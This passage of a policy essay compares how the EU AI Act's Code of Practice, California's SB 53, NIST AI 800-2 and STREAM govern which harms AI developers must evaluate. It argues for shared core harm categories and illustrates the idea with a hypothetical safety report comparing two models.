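Companies can voluntarily use the *Code of Practice* to show that they comply. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks and decide which apply to their model. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) adds that this will often require at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice.

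BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that, before putting a model on the market, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on how they identified, analysed and reduced these risks. But the public may see little of it. *Article 55* requires officials to keep the documents they receive confidential, and the Code asks for a published summary only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A regulator may therefore learn that a developer left something out without buyers finding out.

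California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments and the results. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law covers help with mass-casualty weapons, some crimes and cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developers' control. Weapons is the only one of the running example's four categories that clearly falls under the law. SB 53 also includes a limited version of the rule on naming omissions. Developers may redact details for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those reasons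 allow.

The other two documents are voluntary. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published AI 800-2, a draft of recommended practices for running automated benchmarks on language models and reporting the results. STREAM, a standard from 2025, lists what a developer should disclose about tests for chemical and biological risks, such as how the tests were built and graded.

| Document | What it fixes | What the developer still chooses |
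|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | A duty to evaluate systemic risks | Which risks to test and how, subject to the regulator |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Four risks | Further risks, test prompts and weights |
| SB 53 | The definition of catastrophic risk | Tests and thresholds |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Nothing binding | The whole scope |
| STREAM | What to disclose about a chemical or biological test | Which tests to run, and all other harms |

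The developer therefore keeps much of the choice in every case. The Code comes closest to a core set, but it names four risks and lets the developer choose how to test for them. It would not have helped a buyer comparing A with B, because their order depends mainly on privacy, which is not one of the four risks.

The EU could go further with a harmonised European standard that specifies categories, prompts and judges. Under *Article 55*, providers may rely on codes of practice until a harmonised standard is published. Companies that follow the standard would be presumed to comply with the obligations it covers. That would give them a practical reason to use the same tests, much as drug companies had with the rheumatoid arthritis set.

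### Three objections

Some people worry that detailed results would help attackers. If a table shows that one model often gives usable instructions for nerve agents, an attacker knows which model to try. That can justify withholding results for very narrow weapons categories, but not for broad ones. An attacker can learn roughly the same thing about a broad category by putting a few dozen requests to several models, which an ordinary buyer probably won't do. For weapons, a developer could publish only whether its model met a limit fixed in advance and send the full results to a regulator. The public report should still name the category and whoever holds the figures, so that developers can't use confidentiality to hide that they never ran a test.

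Another objection is that a fixed set of harm categories leads developers to train for the test. The outside body can write new, secret prompts for each round, but developers will still work harder on listed harms than on unlisted ones. Much of that effort is useful if the list is well chosen, but unlisted harms may get worse without anyone noticing.

Unannounced tests would reduce that problem. Suppose the outside body keeps 12 further categories in reserve and tests each new model on two of them, chosen at random. A neglected category has a one in six chance of being chosen for each release, and about a two in three chance of being chosen at least once over six releases. That may be enough to discourage neglect, though it would catch many problems late.

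The third objection is that new risks need new categories. A list from 2022 would probably have left out AI agents that delete files or move money, and a rigid core set could direct attention to old problems. Medical core sets are only a minimum, so researchers can always add outcomes. An AI core set could work the same way, as long as only the core categories count towards the shared score. Otherwise developers could raise their scores by adding categories on which their models do well.

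When the core set changes, old and new scores are no longer comparable. The outside body could score each model on both versions for one round and publish both rankings, so readers could see which changes in rank came from the models and which from the new scope. Each update costs money and reopens the argument about what belongs in the set, so a fixed schedule, such as once a year, would be better than making changes whenever a company asks.

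### A report on models A and B

Suppose the evaluator preregistered the running example's four categories with equal weights and left out hate speech because it had no reliable judge for that category. The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals.

| Category | Model A: failures | Model B: failures | Lower average without this category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 4 of 100 (2–10%) | 8 of 100 (4–15%) | B |
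| Self-harm | 6 of 100 (3–12%) | 9 of 100 (5–16%) | B |
| Privacy | 20 of 100 (13–29%) | 5 of 100 (2–11%) | A |
| Weapons | 2 of 100 (1–7%) | 4 of 100 (2–10%) | B |
| **All four** | **32 of 400 (8.0%)** | **26 of 400 (6.5%)** | |
| Hate speech | Not tested: no reliable judge | Not tested: no reliable judge | |

Model B failed less often than model A overall, but the difference could be due to chance. The order reverses if privacy is left out. Model A did clearly worse on privacy, while its lower failure rates on fraud, self-harm and weapons could each be due to chance. These results apply only to the prompts and judge used in these four categories, so they do not show which model is safer in general.
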